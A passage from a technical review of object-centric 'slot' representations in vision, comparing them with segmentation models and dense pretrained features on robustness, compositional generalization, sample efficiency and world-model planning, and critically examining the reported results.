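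This is good evidence that separating objects helps, but the separation happens over time, without slots. It also doesn't show that scaling alone is enough, because people designed training examples that list objects one by one. Haputhanthri and colleagues doubt that writing such examples would be feasible for a broad range of tasks. On real photographs, both versions did poorly even with the numbers of objects they had trained on.

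Models can benefit from having a separate way to refer to each object, even without extra training. In *Diagnosing the Reference Gap*, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026) drew scenes full of geometric shapes and asked models to count one kind. They then printed a number on every shape, including the kinds not being counted, so the numbers didn't give away the answer. Accuracy rose by 6 points for Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, and by about 17 for GPT-5.4 mini and Qwen3-VL. In one example without numbers, GPT-5.4 mini referred to shapes by vague locations and counted the same ellipse twice.

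Such references helped all six Qwen3-VL models tested, which ranged from 2 billion to 235 billion parameters. A more than hundredfold increase in size didn't make them unnecessary, which is evidence that scale alone won't fix the problem. But these models all belong to one family, and Chen and colleagues didn't test GPT-6 Astra, which kept its own written lists of objects and coordinates in ARC-AGI-3. Gemini also numbered the shapes itself in 52% of its answers on the unnumbered scenes.

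Some failures that look like confusion between objects are actually reasoning errors. *Seeing vs. Counting* (2026) tested gemini-3.8-flash on transcribing diagrams and answering questions about them. For 115 of its 144 wrong answers (80%), the model had transcribed the diagram exactly, so the mistake was in the reasoning. Slots could have prevented few of those errors. Smaller models in the same experiments misread far more of the diagrams, so better object representations might help them more.

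### Segmentation models against slots

A developer who wants separate objects doesn't have to wait for them to emerge. Large segmentation models already outline objects in images unlike those they trained on. Didolkar and colleagues had found SAM well ahead of their slot model, and Rubinstein and colleagues added HQES, a segmentation model trained on far fewer images. They compared both with slot models on MOVi-E, the crowded synthetic scenes that none of the models in the table had trained on, using FG-ARI for grouping and mBO for the fit of the outlines:

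| Model | Training images with mask labels | FG-ARI | mBO |
|---|---|---|---|
| SlotDiffusion | None | 67.6 | 26.4 |
| FT-DINOSAUR | None | 71.1 | 29.9 |
| HQES | 151,000 | 87.2 | 63.8 |
| SAM | 11 million | 84.7 | 69.7 |

HQES's mBO was more than twice that of FT-DINOSAUR, the best slot model. HQES trained on only 151,000 images, so its advantage doesn't depend on a dataset as large as SAM's.

The comparison is also unequal because the segmentation models trained on images in which people had outlined the objects, while the slot models had to find objects without such labels. The scores therefore can't show that slots are a worse way to learn from the same information. They also don't show that objects emerge from general training, because the segmentation models were trained specifically to outline them. As Brooks would expect, people still supplied knowledge about objects, but through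 the labels instead of the architecture.

Rubinstein and colleagues reply that researchers have no good reason to forbid labels when strong segmentation models already exist. This argument is persuasive for a developer who only needs masks for everyday images. Learning without labels is still useful where existing segmentation models fail and drawing new outlines would be expensive, and for scientists who want to know how a learner could discover objects for itself.

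### What the OCCAM test shows

An outline isn't yet a representation that another network can use. Rubinstein and colleagues therefore built OCCAM, short for Object-Centric Classification with Applied Masks, which needs no further training. It works in four steps:

1. A segmentation model or slot model produces a mask for each object.
2. For each mask, OCCAM replaces everything outside it with grey, crops the image around the object and enlarges the result.
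3. A pretrained encoder such as CLIP processes each of these pictures separately.
4. A selector picks the picture that seems to show the main object, and a classifier labels it.

The aim is to stop the classifier from relying on backgrounds. Waterbirds, a standard test of this problem, consists of cut-out birds pasted onto pictures of land or sea, and the classifier must say whether each one is a land bird or a sea bird. A classifier that relies on the background will mistake a land bird over water for a sea bird. The usual score is worst-group accuracy, which is the accuracy on the combination of bird and background that the classifier handles worst.

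With CLIP ViT-L, masks from HQES raised this score from 83.6% to 96.0%. But the 96.0% relies on a selector that uses the true label to pick the masked picture that gives the correct answer the highest probability. With two possible labels, the selector will choose a picture that the classifier gets right if there is one, and that picture could show a patch of sea instead of the bird. Rubinstein and colleagues say the selector is meant to measure mask quality, not for practical use.

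The best practical selector works without using the label. Five CLIP models classify every masked picture, and the selector chooses the picture with the highest average confidence. It scored 86.8%, so the realistic gain was 3.2 points instead of 12.4. A simpler selector, which used the highest probability from a single CLIP model, scored 78.6%, worse than using the unmasked image.

The 96.0% is still a reasonable estimate of what good selection could achieve. When Rubinstein and colleagues used the true outlines of the birds, the score was 96.7%. They also inspected 100 of the label-aided choices, and all but five showed the main object. The gain therefore comes mostly from isolating the bird rather than from exploiting the label through some other part of the image.

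They repeated the test on other datasets with misleading backgrounds. The table gives worst-group accuracy for Waterbirds and UrbanCars and ordinary accuracy for the other two:

| Dataset | No masks | Slot masks, no label | HQES masks, no label | Slot masks, true label | HQES masks, true label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 83.6 | 83.8 | 86.8 | 92.1 | 96.0 |
| UrbanCars | 87.2 | 95.2 | 95.2 | 98.4 | 100.0 |
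| ImageNet-9 | 91.9 | 84.0 | 88.6 | 93.8 | 95.2 |
| ImageNet-D | 17.6 | 52.4 | 60.4 | 57.7 | 68.0 |

The slot masks come from FT-DINOSAUR. When the selector was not given the correct label, they barely improved results on Waterbirds but matched HQES masks on UrbanCars. On ImageNet-9, both kinds of mask made results worse unless the selector was given the label. On ImageNet-D, the gain was large even without the label, and it is still large when measured against the 23.5% that Rubinstein and colleagues report elsewhere for CLIP without masks.

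Separating objects can therefore make a classifier much more robust if something else identifies the relevant object. The same results are evidence against slots being the best way to separate objects, since HQES masks did at least as well in every comparison in the table. But slots still helped in several cases, without having been trained on outlines.

These four datasets also exaggerate how much backgrounds usually matter, because their makers combined objects and backgrounds artificially. CounterAnimals uses real photographs of animals against typical backgrounds, such as polar bears on snow, and unusual ones, such as polar bears on dirt. CLIP's accuracy was 15.0 points lower on the photographs with unusual backgrounds. With HQES masks and the label-free selector, the gap was still 8.8 points, and using the true label reduced it only to 8.5. Rubinstein and colleagues conclude that many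 of the photographs with unusual backgrounds are simply harder to classify, which separating objects from their backgrounds would not change.

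## Sample efficiency and new combinations of familiar properties

Advocates expect slots to protect a classifier from misleading backgrounds. They also expect a model that represents objects separately to learn from fewer images and to recognise objects whose properties it has seen only in other combinations. Kapl and colleagues ran the most controlled test of the last two claims, comparing two pretrained encoders with slot versions of the same encoders.

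The experiments used three synthetic worlds. CLEVRTex has 192 possible objects, each combining one of 8 shapes, 3 sizes and 8 materials. MOVi-C has 108, made from 36 kinds of everyday item in 3 sizes, and Super-CLEVR has 2,688 vehicles that vary in five properties. The "easy" training set used the 80% of possible objects not reserved for testing, "medium" used 40% of all objects and "hard" used 20%. Super-CLEVR was too easy at those levels, so its training sets used 10%, 5% and 1%. Every training set had 40,000 images, each showing three to six objects, with about 42 questions per image.

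The slot versions learned to reconstruct the encoder's features, as DINOSAUR does. A transformer with two or five layers then received the question along with either the slots or the dense features, and picked an answer from a fixed list. The table shows its accuracy on CLEVRTex images of the reserved objects:

| Input to the answering transformer | Layers | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
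| DINOv2, 256 vectors | 2 | 69.5 | 58.8 | 50.0 |
| DINOv2 slots, 7 vectors | 2 | 76.5 | 71.2 | 55.6 |
| SigLIP2, 196 vectors | 2 | 74.1 | 65.6 | 51.4 |
| SigLIP2 slots, 7 vectors | 2 | 83.4 | 75.4 | 58.4 |
| DINOv2, 256 vectors | 5 | 85.4 | 70.3 | 55.4 |
| DINOv2 slots, 7 vectors | 5 | 82.5 | 73.3 | 55.5 |
| SigLIP2, 196 vectors | 5 | 88.0 | 76.7 | 58.4 |
| SigLIP2 slots, 7 vectors | 5 | 86.9 | 76.9 | 59.3 |
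| True properties of each object | 5 | 99.2 | 97.5 | 76.2 |
| Question only, no image | 5 | 42.0 | 41.8 | 41.4 |

On the easy set, DINOv2 slots gain with two layers and lose with five, but they compare better when training is less diverse. With two layers, they gain 12.3 points on the medium set and 5.6 on the hard set (calculated before rounding). With five, they gain 3.0 and 0.1. SigLIP2 follows the same pattern.

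Much of the two-layer gain is not specific to new combinations. Slots also beat DINOv2's dense features on images of familiar objects, by 5.1, 6.3 and 2.8 points. Slots are apparently easier for a small transformer to use, whether or not the objects are new. The five-layer result on the medium set is better evidence of generalization, because slots scored 3.5 points lower there on familiar objects but 3.0 points higher on new ones.

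The modest effect isn't surprising, because Kapl and colleagues tested new combinations of properties within one object, whereas the theorems about slots concern new combinations of objects. Even when the answering transformer received a list of every object's true properties, its accuracy on new objects was only 76.2% after training on the hard set, although it was almost perfect on familiar ones. Some of the failure therefore comes from how the transformer learns to use properties, which a better image representation can't fix.

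When the answering transformer had five layers, changing the encoder affected accuracy more than adding slots did. Replacing DINOv2's dense features with SigLIP2's raised accuracy by 2.6, 6.4 and 3.0 points. SigLIP2 was the larger encoder, so Sutton would predict this kind of improvement, but the two encoders were also trained differently.

CLEVRTex was also the most favourable world for slots. On the other two, DINOv2 slots gained at most 1.6 points with two layers, and the differences ranged from −3.5 to +0.4 with five. With five layers, SigLIP2's dense features scored higher than its slots at all three levels of Super-CLEVR. The tables give no margins of error, so differences of a few tenths of a point mean little.

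Seven slots weren't the best choice, however. With 11 slots and five layers, the DINOv2 version scored 85.7, 74.3 and 56.8 on CLEVRTex, beating the dense features at every level while using 11 vectors to their 256. With five slots, too few for scenes of up to six objects, it scored only 71.9 on the easy set. Trying several slot counts on the test images gives slots a small advantage, but Kapl and colleagues also tried larger answering transformers, with up to 15 layers, which didn't consistently help the dense features. The apparent disadvantage of slots on easy CLEVRTex may therefore come from a poorly chosen slot count.

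### Whether fewer vectors explain the gain

Shorter input alone doesn't explain the gain from slots. To test whether a small transformer simply works better with seven vectors than with 256, Kapl and colleagues shortened the dense features without using slots. They added a cross-attention layer with seven learned queries, each of which takes a weighted mean of the dense features, and trained it together with the answering transformer. With two layers, this lowered DINOv2's scores on CLEVRTex by 1.2, 4.8 and 2.3 points, whereas slots had raised them.

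A second control averaged the dense features within clusters found by k-means. With seven clusters, this discarded too much information and scored below the full grid on the easy set, by 16.5 points with two layers and 32.6 with five. Kapl and colleagues then ran k-means with 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 64 clusters, and kept all the averages plus the encoder's summary of the whole image, for 128 vectors in total. This came within about a point of the full grid with two layers, but still fell well short of the slots on CLEVRTex.

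A reversed version of the first control used cross-attention to expand seven slots into 256 vectors. With two layers, the gains over DINOv2 on the three sets shrank from 7.0 to 0.1 points, from 12.3 to 9.8, and from 5.6 to 1.0. The expansion added no information about the image but removed most of the advantage on two of the three sets, so the compact format seems to matter when the grouping is good.

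None of these controls accounts for a difference in training. Kapl and colleagues trained a separate slot model on each version of each world for 300,000 steps before any training on questions. The dense encoders had no such training on CLEVRTex or MOVi-C. The cross-attention layer learned from the same images, but only through the questions. A fairer comparison would use an unstructured module that also compresses the image into seven vectors and learns by reconstructing features. Kapl and colleagues tried replacing Slot Attention with cross-attention in this way and got poor results, but they say the replacement may have needed more tuning. So some of the benefit credited to slots could come from extra training on images from these worlds.

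The encoders were also small, including the DINOv2 network, which was the "small" version. A larger one might separate objects well enough to make slots less useful, or it might give slots better features to group. The scenes are synthetic, with at most six objects and a known list of properties, which makes it possible to control the combinations. Using unfamiliar backgrounds in the MOVi-C tests hardly changed the results, so the new objects seem to be the main difficulty there.

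### Fewer images and less computation

To measure sample efficiency, Kapl and colleagues trained the answering transformer on sets of 1,024 to 40,000 images. On the easy MOVi-C set, slots generalized better than dense features at every size when the transformer had two layers. With five layers, the dense features matched or slightly outperformed the slots only at 40,000 images. On the hard set, the dense features did not outperform the DINOv2 slots at any size.

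The size of this advantage is hard to judge when there are few images, because both kinds of model then barely beat a transformer given only the questions. The comparison may also favour slots, because the paper describes one slot model per version of each world. If the same slot model was used for every sample size, it had already been trained on thousands of unlabelled images that aren't counted in the "1,024-image" condition. The advantage would still be useful to a developer with many images and few labelled questions, but this is a weaker claim than learning from 1,024 images alone.

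The savings in computation are clearer, though they cover only part of the system. Each training step of the answering transformer took about four times as much computation with DINOv2's 256 vectors as with seven slots. On the easy Super-CLEVR set, the dense features needed 1.5 times the computation to match the slots' best score, and ended 3.5 points higher after using three times as much. On the hard set, they still scored lower than the slots after using three times the computation. *Object-Centric Representations Generalize Better Compositionally with Less Compute* (Kapl, Mamaghan and colleagues, 2025), an earlier workshop version, reported a saving of roughly four to eight times.

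These figures exclude the training of the slot model, which processed about 38 million images, counting repeats (300,000 steps of 128 images each). A developer who trains a slot model for one dataset and uses it for one set of questions may save nothing overall.

### Earlier tests and real photographs

The first systematic tests of these claims compared slots with much weaker models. In *Generalization and Robustness Implications in Object-Centric Learning*, Dittadi, Papa and colleagues (2022) trained four object-centric models on five synthetic datasets and compared them with variational autoencoders, which compress a whole image into one vector. When they gave one object in the test images a new colour, shape or texture, predictions about the other objects stayed almost as accurate as before, which is the independence that advocates of slots hope for.

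When the whole scene was changed, such as by cropping it, covering part of it or adding more objects, some models still separated objects and others didn't, and predictions of object properties could get much worse. Dittadi and colleagues didn't compare these models with a pretrained encoder, so their study can't show whether slots are more robust than a large general network.

*Exploring the Effectiveness of Object-Centric Representations in Visual Question Answering* (Mamaghan, Papa and colleagues, 2024) compared object-centric models with large pretrained encoders by training 684 transformers to answer questions from 15 kinds of image representation. Kapl and colleagues later adopted this setup. The pretrained encoders matched or beat the best object-centric models without being adapted to the datasets. Adding slots to DINOv2 improved results on CLEVRTex and on Multi-dSprites, a set of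 flat coloured shapes, but slightly worsened them on CLEVR, where the slot model was very sensitive to its settings. DINOv2's dense features, without slots, nearly matched the slot version when the answering transformer had five or more layers.

Mamaghan and colleagues infer that dense features contain the necessary information but that extracting it takes more processing. They found the same pattern on GQA, a set of questions about real photographs, so it isn't confined to synthetic scenes. But these tests didn't hold out combinations of properties, and Mamaghan and colleagues acknowledge that large differences in the models' size and training data make direct comparison difficult.

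Their results also show that having no division into parts can be a serious handicap. They trained a variational autoencoder, which encodes each image as a single vector, on eight times as many images as a slot model and for five times as many steps. Even with a 20-layer transformer to answer questions, it did worse than Slot Attention with a two-layer one. But DINOv2's dense features also beat the autoencoder, so dividing the image into a grid of patches was enough to avoid the problem.

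A harder test is to connect slots to a language model. Singh, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2026), in *Evaluating Object-Centric Models beyond Object Discovery*, replaced the image encoder of a vision-language model with different slot models. They first trained a small network to translate slots into vectors that the language model could use, then trained that network and the language model together on 665,000 examples of instructions about images. They could then run many tests on one trained system without further training. The table gives accuracy with Qwen2-7B, a language model with 7 billion parameters. The "blind" version received random noise in place of the image.

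| Benchmark | What it tests | Blind | DINOv2, 196 vectors | DINOv2 slots, 7 vectors | mFRESA, 7 slots |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VQAv2 | General questions about photographs | 45.8 | 74.9 | 66.2 | 69.9 |
| GQA | Questions about objects and relations | 40.3 | 61.8 | 56.3 | 58.3 |
| POPE | Whether an object is present | 65.1 | 83.3 | 82.5 | 82.7 |
| OOD-CV | Unusual textures and backgrounds | 51.0 | 58.4 | 56.7 | 57.3 |
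| SugarCrepe | Telling a true caption from a near miss | 53.3 | 88.1 | 78.2 | 83.2 |
| NaturalBench | Paired questions that defeat guessing | 0.5 | 9.9 | 6.2 | 6.8 |

mFRESA is a slot model that Singh and colleagues built as a stronger baseline. Its slots must reconstruct the image's pixels and a description of its edges as well as DINOv2's features.

Singh and colleagues call slots competitive given how few vectors they use. That is reasonable for object detection and unusual textures, but the ordinary DINOv2 slots trail by more than 8 points on VQAv2 and by almost 10 on SugarCrepe, the test closest to compositional generalization. The SugarCrepe result seems to contradict Kapl and colleagues.

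The two studies differ in ways that could explain this. A language model with 7 billion parameters can extract a lot from dense features, and slots had already lost most of their advantage when Kapl and colleagues went from two layers to five. Real photographs also often contain more than seven things, and details that a slot may drop. Singh and colleagues didn't test a version of DINOv2 reduced to seven vectors without slots, so their results can't separate the effect of slots from the effect of using 28 times fewer vectors. The combinations in SugarCrepe's captions also aren't guaranteed to be new to the model.

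With a smaller language model, Phi-2, the best slot model outscored DINOv2 by 39.1% to 37.0% on one kind of counterfactual question, such as how many dogs there would be if two left. With Qwen2-7B, DINOv2 was ahead again, by 45.7% to 42.3%. Singh and colleagues caution that answering such questions doesn't require an understanding of causes. On the yes-or-no versions, the blind system outscored every system that received the image.

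Better segmentation didn't reliably lead to better answers. FT-DINOSAUR, whose masks fit the objects in COCO best, did worse than the plain DINOv2 slots on most of the question-answering tests. Mamaghan and colleagues had found that on CLEVRTex, STEVE, a slot model designed for video, segmented objects poorly but came second among object-centric models at answering questions. The segmentation scores that most papers on slots report are therefore a poor guide to how useful the slots are.

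Singh and colleagues also tested whether correct answers come from the right slots. For each question, they estimated which slots most influenced the answer and measured how far those slots' masks overlapped with the objects the question was about. With DINOv2 slots and Qwen2-7B, 68.5% of answers were correct. Dividing their combined score by this accuracy gives an average overlap of about 18% for correct answers, compared with about 48% when they measured overlap without considering which slots influenced the answer. The method for estimating influence is crude, but the result suggests caution in using slots to explain answers, because a slot with a neat mask around a dog may not be the one that led the model to answer "dog".

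### More images or more combinations

Sutton would expect slots to become unnecessary with enough data. When Mamaghan and colleagues increased the Multi-dSprites training set from 40,000 images to 320,000, most models' error rates fell by a similar 20–40%, with or without slots, so the extra images didn't clearly favour either approach.

The content of the training images may matter more than their number. In *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025) trained ordinary networks to name two properties of a single object, such as its colour and shape. Each property has $n$ possible values, and in training each value appears with only $k$ values of the other property. With three colours, three shapes ($n = 3$) and $k = 2$, the network is trained on six of the nine combinations and has to recognise the other three.

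With four times as many training images of the same combinations of properties, the networks were still 60–80% less accurate on unseen combinations than on familiar ones. Adding new combinations to the training data helped much more. When training covered over 75% of the combinations, accuracy on the rest exceeded 90% on most of the datasets.

The test of quantity was unusually harsh, however, because it used $k = 1$. If every red object is a ball and every ball is red, a network can't learn from any number of pictures whether "red" refers to color or shape. Uselis and colleagues show that quantity can't replace diversity, but not that more data is useless once diversity is adequate. Kapl and colleagues found that doubling the training images in MOVi-C from about 8,000 to 16,000 improved generalization most on the more diverse sets. Nearly all their models did at least as well with 16,000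 images from the easy set as with all 40,000 from the medium one.

Uselis and colleagues also examined how the successful networks represented combinations. As diversity rose, the vector for an object came closer to a sum of one vector for each property:

$$u_{\text{red ball}} = u_{\text{red}} + u_{\text{ball}}$$

They prove that if this holds exactly, and the property vectors are sufficiently independent, two combinations per value are enough. Suppose that a network has seen red balls, blue balls and blue cones, but never a red cone. It can work out where red cones belong from the other three:

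$$u_{\text{red ball}} - u_{\text{blue ball}} + u_{\text{blue cone}} = u_{\text{red}} + u_{\text{cone}}$$

Pretrained encoders have part of this structure. Uselis and colleagues, using two combinations per value, could read some properties from DINOv2 or CLIP with over 90% accuracy on new combinations, but others much less well. CLIP was better on colour and DINOv2 on shape. Both encoders did better than a network trained from scratch and still improved as the later training became more diverse. Pretraining on web images may not supply that diversity by itself. In LAION-400M, a set of 400 million captioned images, most pairings of common nouns and adjectives, such as "melted apple", rarely or never occur.

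Redhardt, Akram and Schug (2025) reach a seemingly opposite conclusion in *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization*. They trained multilayer perceptrons, plain networks without a transformer's attention, on artificial tasks. Each task combines a few modules from a fixed set by adding up their weights, and the network receives an input and a description of the task. Larger networks trained on more tasks succeeded on combinations they had never seen. With 16 modules combined up to three at a time, the predictions explained at least 95% of the variation in the correct outputs. This held even when the description was only a handful of examples of the task.

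A network could in principle memorise every training task, so Redhardt and colleagues also asked how large a general solution has to be. They prove that the number of neurons needs to grow only in proportion to the number of modules. Doubling the modules from 16 to 32 raises the number of ways to choose 3 of them from 560 to 4,960, but only about doubles the part of the network that has to grow. As modules are added, the general solution therefore becomes smaller relative to one that memorises every combination. The proof shows that a general solution exists but not that training will find it, though the experiments suggest that it often does.

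The disagreement with Uselis and colleagues is mostly about what "more data" means. Redhardt and colleagues increase the number of different tasks, which Uselis and colleagues would call diversity. Neither study finds that repeating the same combinations is enough. Redhardt and colleagues also found that scaling fails when a module is missing from training or very rare, or when one group of modules never appears together with the rest. In the last case, for example, if red and blue objects are always balls or cones, while green and yellow ones are always cubes or rings, no chain of sums and differences leads to a red cube.

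The two studies differ on how many of the possible combinations training has to cover. Uselis and colleagues needed most of them for reliable results, whereas Redhardt and colleagues found that the number of training tasks needed grows more slowly than the total number of tasks, so the necessary share falls as the total grows. Uselis and colleagues worked with small grids, whereas even one percent of a million tasks is 10,000 different examples. Photographs are also harder than a task description that already identifies its parts. Redhardt and colleagues say their result depends on controlling what the training data cover, and that nobody knows how to do this for real data, where the underlying parts are mostly unknown.

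Both studies weaken the argument that a network needs built-in structure to handle new combinations. Redhardt and colleagues also found that, in the networks that generalized, a simple linear probe could recover which modules made up a task, so a readable division into parts can emerge from training. But they add that architecture still affects how much data a network needs, since transformers needed less than their plain networks.

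On CLEVRTex, slots sometimes reduced the required diversity in the same way. With a two-layer answering transformer, DINOv2 slots trained on 40% of the possible objects scored 71.2%, slightly better than the 69.5% for dense features trained on 80%. With five layers, slots trained on 40% of the objects scored only 73.3%, while dense features trained on 80% scored 85.4%. A developer who can use the larger transformer would gain far more from collecting images of new kinds of object than from adding slots.

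## Prediction and planning with object-centric world models

Slots save the most computation when a system reuses them, and a robot can reuse them thousands of times while planning its movements. Planning also tests whether dividing a scene into objects helps a network predict how those objects will move.

A world model is a network that predicts how a scene will change, often given an agent's actions. In an object-centric world model, an encoder turns each video frame into slots. A second network, the predictor, estimates the next frame's slots from the slots of the last few frames and a proposed action. It can then use that estimate as input to predict the slots of the frame after that, without generating images.

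Most of the planning experiments use Push-T, a simulated task in which a blue disc has to push a green T-shaped block onto a grey T-shaped target. The planner receives an image of the desired result and encodes it as goal slots $S_g$. It then looks for the actions $a_t, \dots, a_{t+H-1}$ whose predicted result after $H$ steps is closest to the goal:

$$\min_{a_t,\dots,a_{t+H-1}} \lVert \hat{S}_{t+H} - S_g \rVert^2$$

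Nam, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026), in *Causal-JEPA*, used a search with four steps:

1. Draw 300 random action sequences from a bell curve.
2. Use the world model to predict where each sequence leads, five steps ahead.
3. Keep the 30 sequences that end closest to the goal, and fit a new bell curve to them.
4. Repeat this 30 times, then carry out the average sequence of the last curve.

One plan therefore takes 300 × 30 × 5 = 45,000 predictions, while the encoder processes only the goal image and the few frames the camera recorded. Because slots have no fixed order, the planner may also have to pair each predicted slot with its counterpart in the goal image before measuring the distance.

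### Why fewer vectors make planning cheaper

The main unstructured rival, DINO-WM, plans in the same way but predicts DINOv2's dense features, which represent each frame as 196 vectors of 384 numbers, or 75,264 numbers in total. C-JEPA, the model from Nam and colleagues, uses six vectors of 128 numbers. Four are slots, one represents the action, and one represents the position of the agent's body. Together they have 768 numbers, or 1.02% of DINO-WM's input.

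The computation for attention grows with the square of the number of vectors, so DINO-WM needs 196² = 38,416 comparisons within a frame and C-JEPA needs 6² = 36, about a thousand times fewer. On the same graphics processor, Nam and colleagues ran 50 Push-T attempts in 5,763 seconds with DINO-WM and 673 seconds with C-JEPA, 8.6 times faster. The speedup is much smaller than a thousandfold because attention is only part of the work. Other layers process each vector separately, so their work shrinks in proportion to the number of vectors, and some work hardly shrinks at all.

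These times also leave out the training of the slot encoder. That took 100,000 steps on a version of the Push-T data in which the objects move at random, whereas DINO-WM uses DINOv2 unchanged.

A representation can also be compact without being divided into objects. LeWM, an unstructured world model that learns from pixels without a pretrained encoder, stores a whole frame in one vector of 192 numbers, a quarter of what C-JEPA uses. In *Do-JEPA*, Resani and Shi (2026) measured LeWM's success rate at 83% over 200 Push-T attempts. Saving compute is therefore a reason to choose slots over dense features but not over a single vector, so slots need some other advantage over LeWM.

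### Hiding objects during training

C-JEPA is a joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), a type of model that predicts learned representations instead of pixels. Its main new idea is to hide some objects during training, so that the predictor must infer their behaviour from that of the other objects.

Without this pressure, a predictor can do well by extrapolating each object's own motion. Suppose two equal balls, treated as points, lie on a line. Over six frames, ball A is at positions 0, 2, 4, 6, 6, 6 and ball B is at 6, 6, 6, 6, 8, 10. In the fourth frame, A hits B, stops, and transfers all its speed to B. A predictor that receives all six frames can place B at 12 in the next frame by repeating B's last step, without using A's positions.

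C-JEPA would hide B in every frame except the first. A predictor that doesn't use A can only predict that B stays at 6, which gives a total squared error of 2² + 4² = 20. One that uses the time when A stops can reduce the error to zero.

In place of each hidden slot $i$ at time $\tau$, the predictor receives

$$\tilde{z}^i_\tau = \phi(z^i_{t_0}) + e_\tau$$

where $z^i_{t_0}$ is the object's slot in the first frame, $\phi$ is a learned linear map and $e_\tau$ indicates the time. The first-frame slot is the identity anchor. Since slots have no fixed order, the predictor would otherwise have no way of telling which object it should reconstruct.

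The loss adds up the squared errors on everything hidden, which includes the chosen objects in past frames and all objects in future ones:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{\tau}\ \sum_{i\ \text{hidden at}\ \tau} \lVert \hat{z}^i_\tau - z^i_\tau \rVert^2\right]$$

When the trained model makes plans, it receives the full history and only the future is hidden.

Nam and colleagues tested C-JEPA on CLEVRER, a set of synthetic videos of colliding objects with questions about them. C-JEPA extended each video from 128 to 160 frames by predicting object slots, and a separate transformer answered the questions from the slots. On counterfactual questions, such as what would have happened if one object had been absent, accuracy rose from 47.68% without hiding to 68.81% with up to four of the seven slots hidden during training. Accuracy over all questions rose less, from 82.79% to 89.40%.

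The gain depended on the encoder. Those figures come from VideoSAUR slots, which build on DINOv2. With slots from SAVi, an older model that reconstructs pixels, hiding two objects raised counterfactual accuracy from 41.10% to 60.19%, but hiding four lowered it to 34.06%. Every model in these tests used slots, because the question-answering transformer requires them. The results therefore show that hiding objects can improve an object-centric model, but they don't show that slots predict collisions better than dense features would.

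Push-T does allow that comparison. DINO-WM succeeded in 91.33% of attempts, but success fell to 60.67% when Nam and colleagues gave its predictor slots instead of dense features. Their own predictor raised it to 76.00% without hiding and 88.67% with it. They call the 88.67% result comparable to DINO-WM, which is fair because the gap is only four attempts in 150. But their changes mostly recovered the performance lost by switching to slots.

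Nam and colleagues use "causal" in the model's name to mean predictive links from past to future that hold up when objects are hidden, and they do not claim that the model identifies causes. The two balls show why this is a weaker sense of the word. If training hides A instead of B, the predictor can infer from B's sudden movement that A stopped. It has then learned to infer a cause from its effect, which helps it fill in A's hidden motion but doesn't show which ball pushed the other.

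### Better slots instead of hidden objects

Nazirjonov, Prasanna and colleagues (2026), in *Better Slots, Better Worlds*, suspected that hiding objects mainly makes up for poor slots. VideoSAUR's slots on Push-T split objects into fragments and mix them with the background. The researchers replaced them with slots from SlotContrast, which separated the disc, the block and the background cleanly, and then trained C-JEPA's predictor with and without its extra ingredients. The table gives success rates on Push-T:

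| Slots | Body position supplied | No slots hidden | One hidden | Two hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SlotContrast | No | 84.7% | 72.0% | 34.0% |
| SlotContrast | Yes | 85.3% | 82.7% | 82.7% |
| VideoSAUR | No | 74.7% | 52.0% | 49.3% |
| VideoSAUR | Yes | 73.3% | 85.3% | 83.3% |

The full C-JEPA recipe, with VideoSAUR slots, body position and one hidden slot, reached 85.3%. SlotContrast reached 84.7% without body position or a hidden slot. The difference is well within the variation between runs. Hiding slots helped only when the slots were poor and the model also received the agent's body position.

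Nazirjonov and colleagues think the body position acts as a shortcut. If training hides the disc's slot, the predictor can get the disc's location from the body position instead of inferring it from other objects. Push-T has few other clues to the disc's location, because the target never moves and the block reveals the disc's path only while the two are touching. CLEVRER has up to six objects that collide with one another, so hiding objects may still be useful there even with good slots. Nazirjonov and colleagues tested only Push-T and one other manipulation task.

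They also examined whether better masks lead to better plans, using snapshots of SlotContrast from different stages of training. Success on Push-T rose with the masks' scores over whole clips (correlations of 0.96 for FG-ARI and 0.94 for mBO) and levelled off once the masks were good. By contrast, Singh and colleagues found that better segmentation didn't reliably improve answers about photographs, but they compared different slot models rather than stages of a single one. The information inside the slots probably also improves as an encoder trains, so the correlation can't show that better masks cause better plans.

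The relationship was much weaker on the second task, OGBench-Cube, where a simulated robot arm has to move a cube. The mask scores depend mostly on the large arm and barely on the small cube that matters for the task. The task is also an insensitive test, since random movements succeed 48% of the time.

### Unfamiliar colours, sizes and shapes

To test robustness, Nazirjonov and colleagues trained world models on one version of each task and then changed one thing at a time, such as the colour of the block, the size of the disc or the background. On Push-T, the SlotContrast model held up best when the objects' appearance changed, while DINO-WM's success rate fell moderately and LeWM's collapsed. On OGBench-Cube, the slot model and DINO-WM both stayed close to their normal success rates, but LeWM's fell close to that of random movements when the background colour or camera angle changed.

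Both robust models use frozen, pretrained features, but only one has slots. Nazirjonov and colleagues conclude that pretraining appears to be the main source of robustness to changes in appearance. The evidence supports this but isn't decisive, because LeWM also differs from the other two in compressing the frame into one vector, so a new background alters the only vector it has. Testing a model that uses a single vector from a pretrained encoder would show which difference matters.

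The slots' small lead over DINO-WM is also hard to interpret because the SlotContrast model used DINOv3 features, while DINO-WM used the older DINOv2. None of the models performed well with new shapes on Push-T. A square pushes the block differently than a disc does, and isolating the square in a slot doesn't teach the model the new physics.

Still, of the three approaches, only the slot models were both compact and robust on these tasks. DINO-WM is robust but slow, and LeWM is compact but fragile.

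### Training on paired simulations

Resani and Shi make a different criticism of C-JEPA, that hiding an object changes what the predictor receives but not the recorded events. Their method, Do-JEPA, saves the exact state of a simulator and runs it twice from that state, once with an action and once with a reference action, such as doing nothing. The model learns to predict the difference between the two outcomes, which is the effect of the action.

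To compare the methods, Resani and Shi re-implemented C-JEPA's training on C-JEPA's own frozen slots for Push-T. They added a pattern to the image border that went with certain kinds of contact during training, and reversed this link in the test. They also trained a control on the same paired simulations as Do-JEPA, but as ordinary examples, without ever comparing the two outcomes. The last column measures how well each model tells whether an action will move the block at all, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect:

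| Training | Error in block position (pixels) | Error in the action's effect (pixels) | Detecting whether the block moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden objects, as in C-JEPA | 39.0 | 20.3 | 0.49 |
| Control with the same extra data | 24.9 | 16.8 | 0.67 |
| Do-JEPA | 27.2 | 17.9 | 0.69 |

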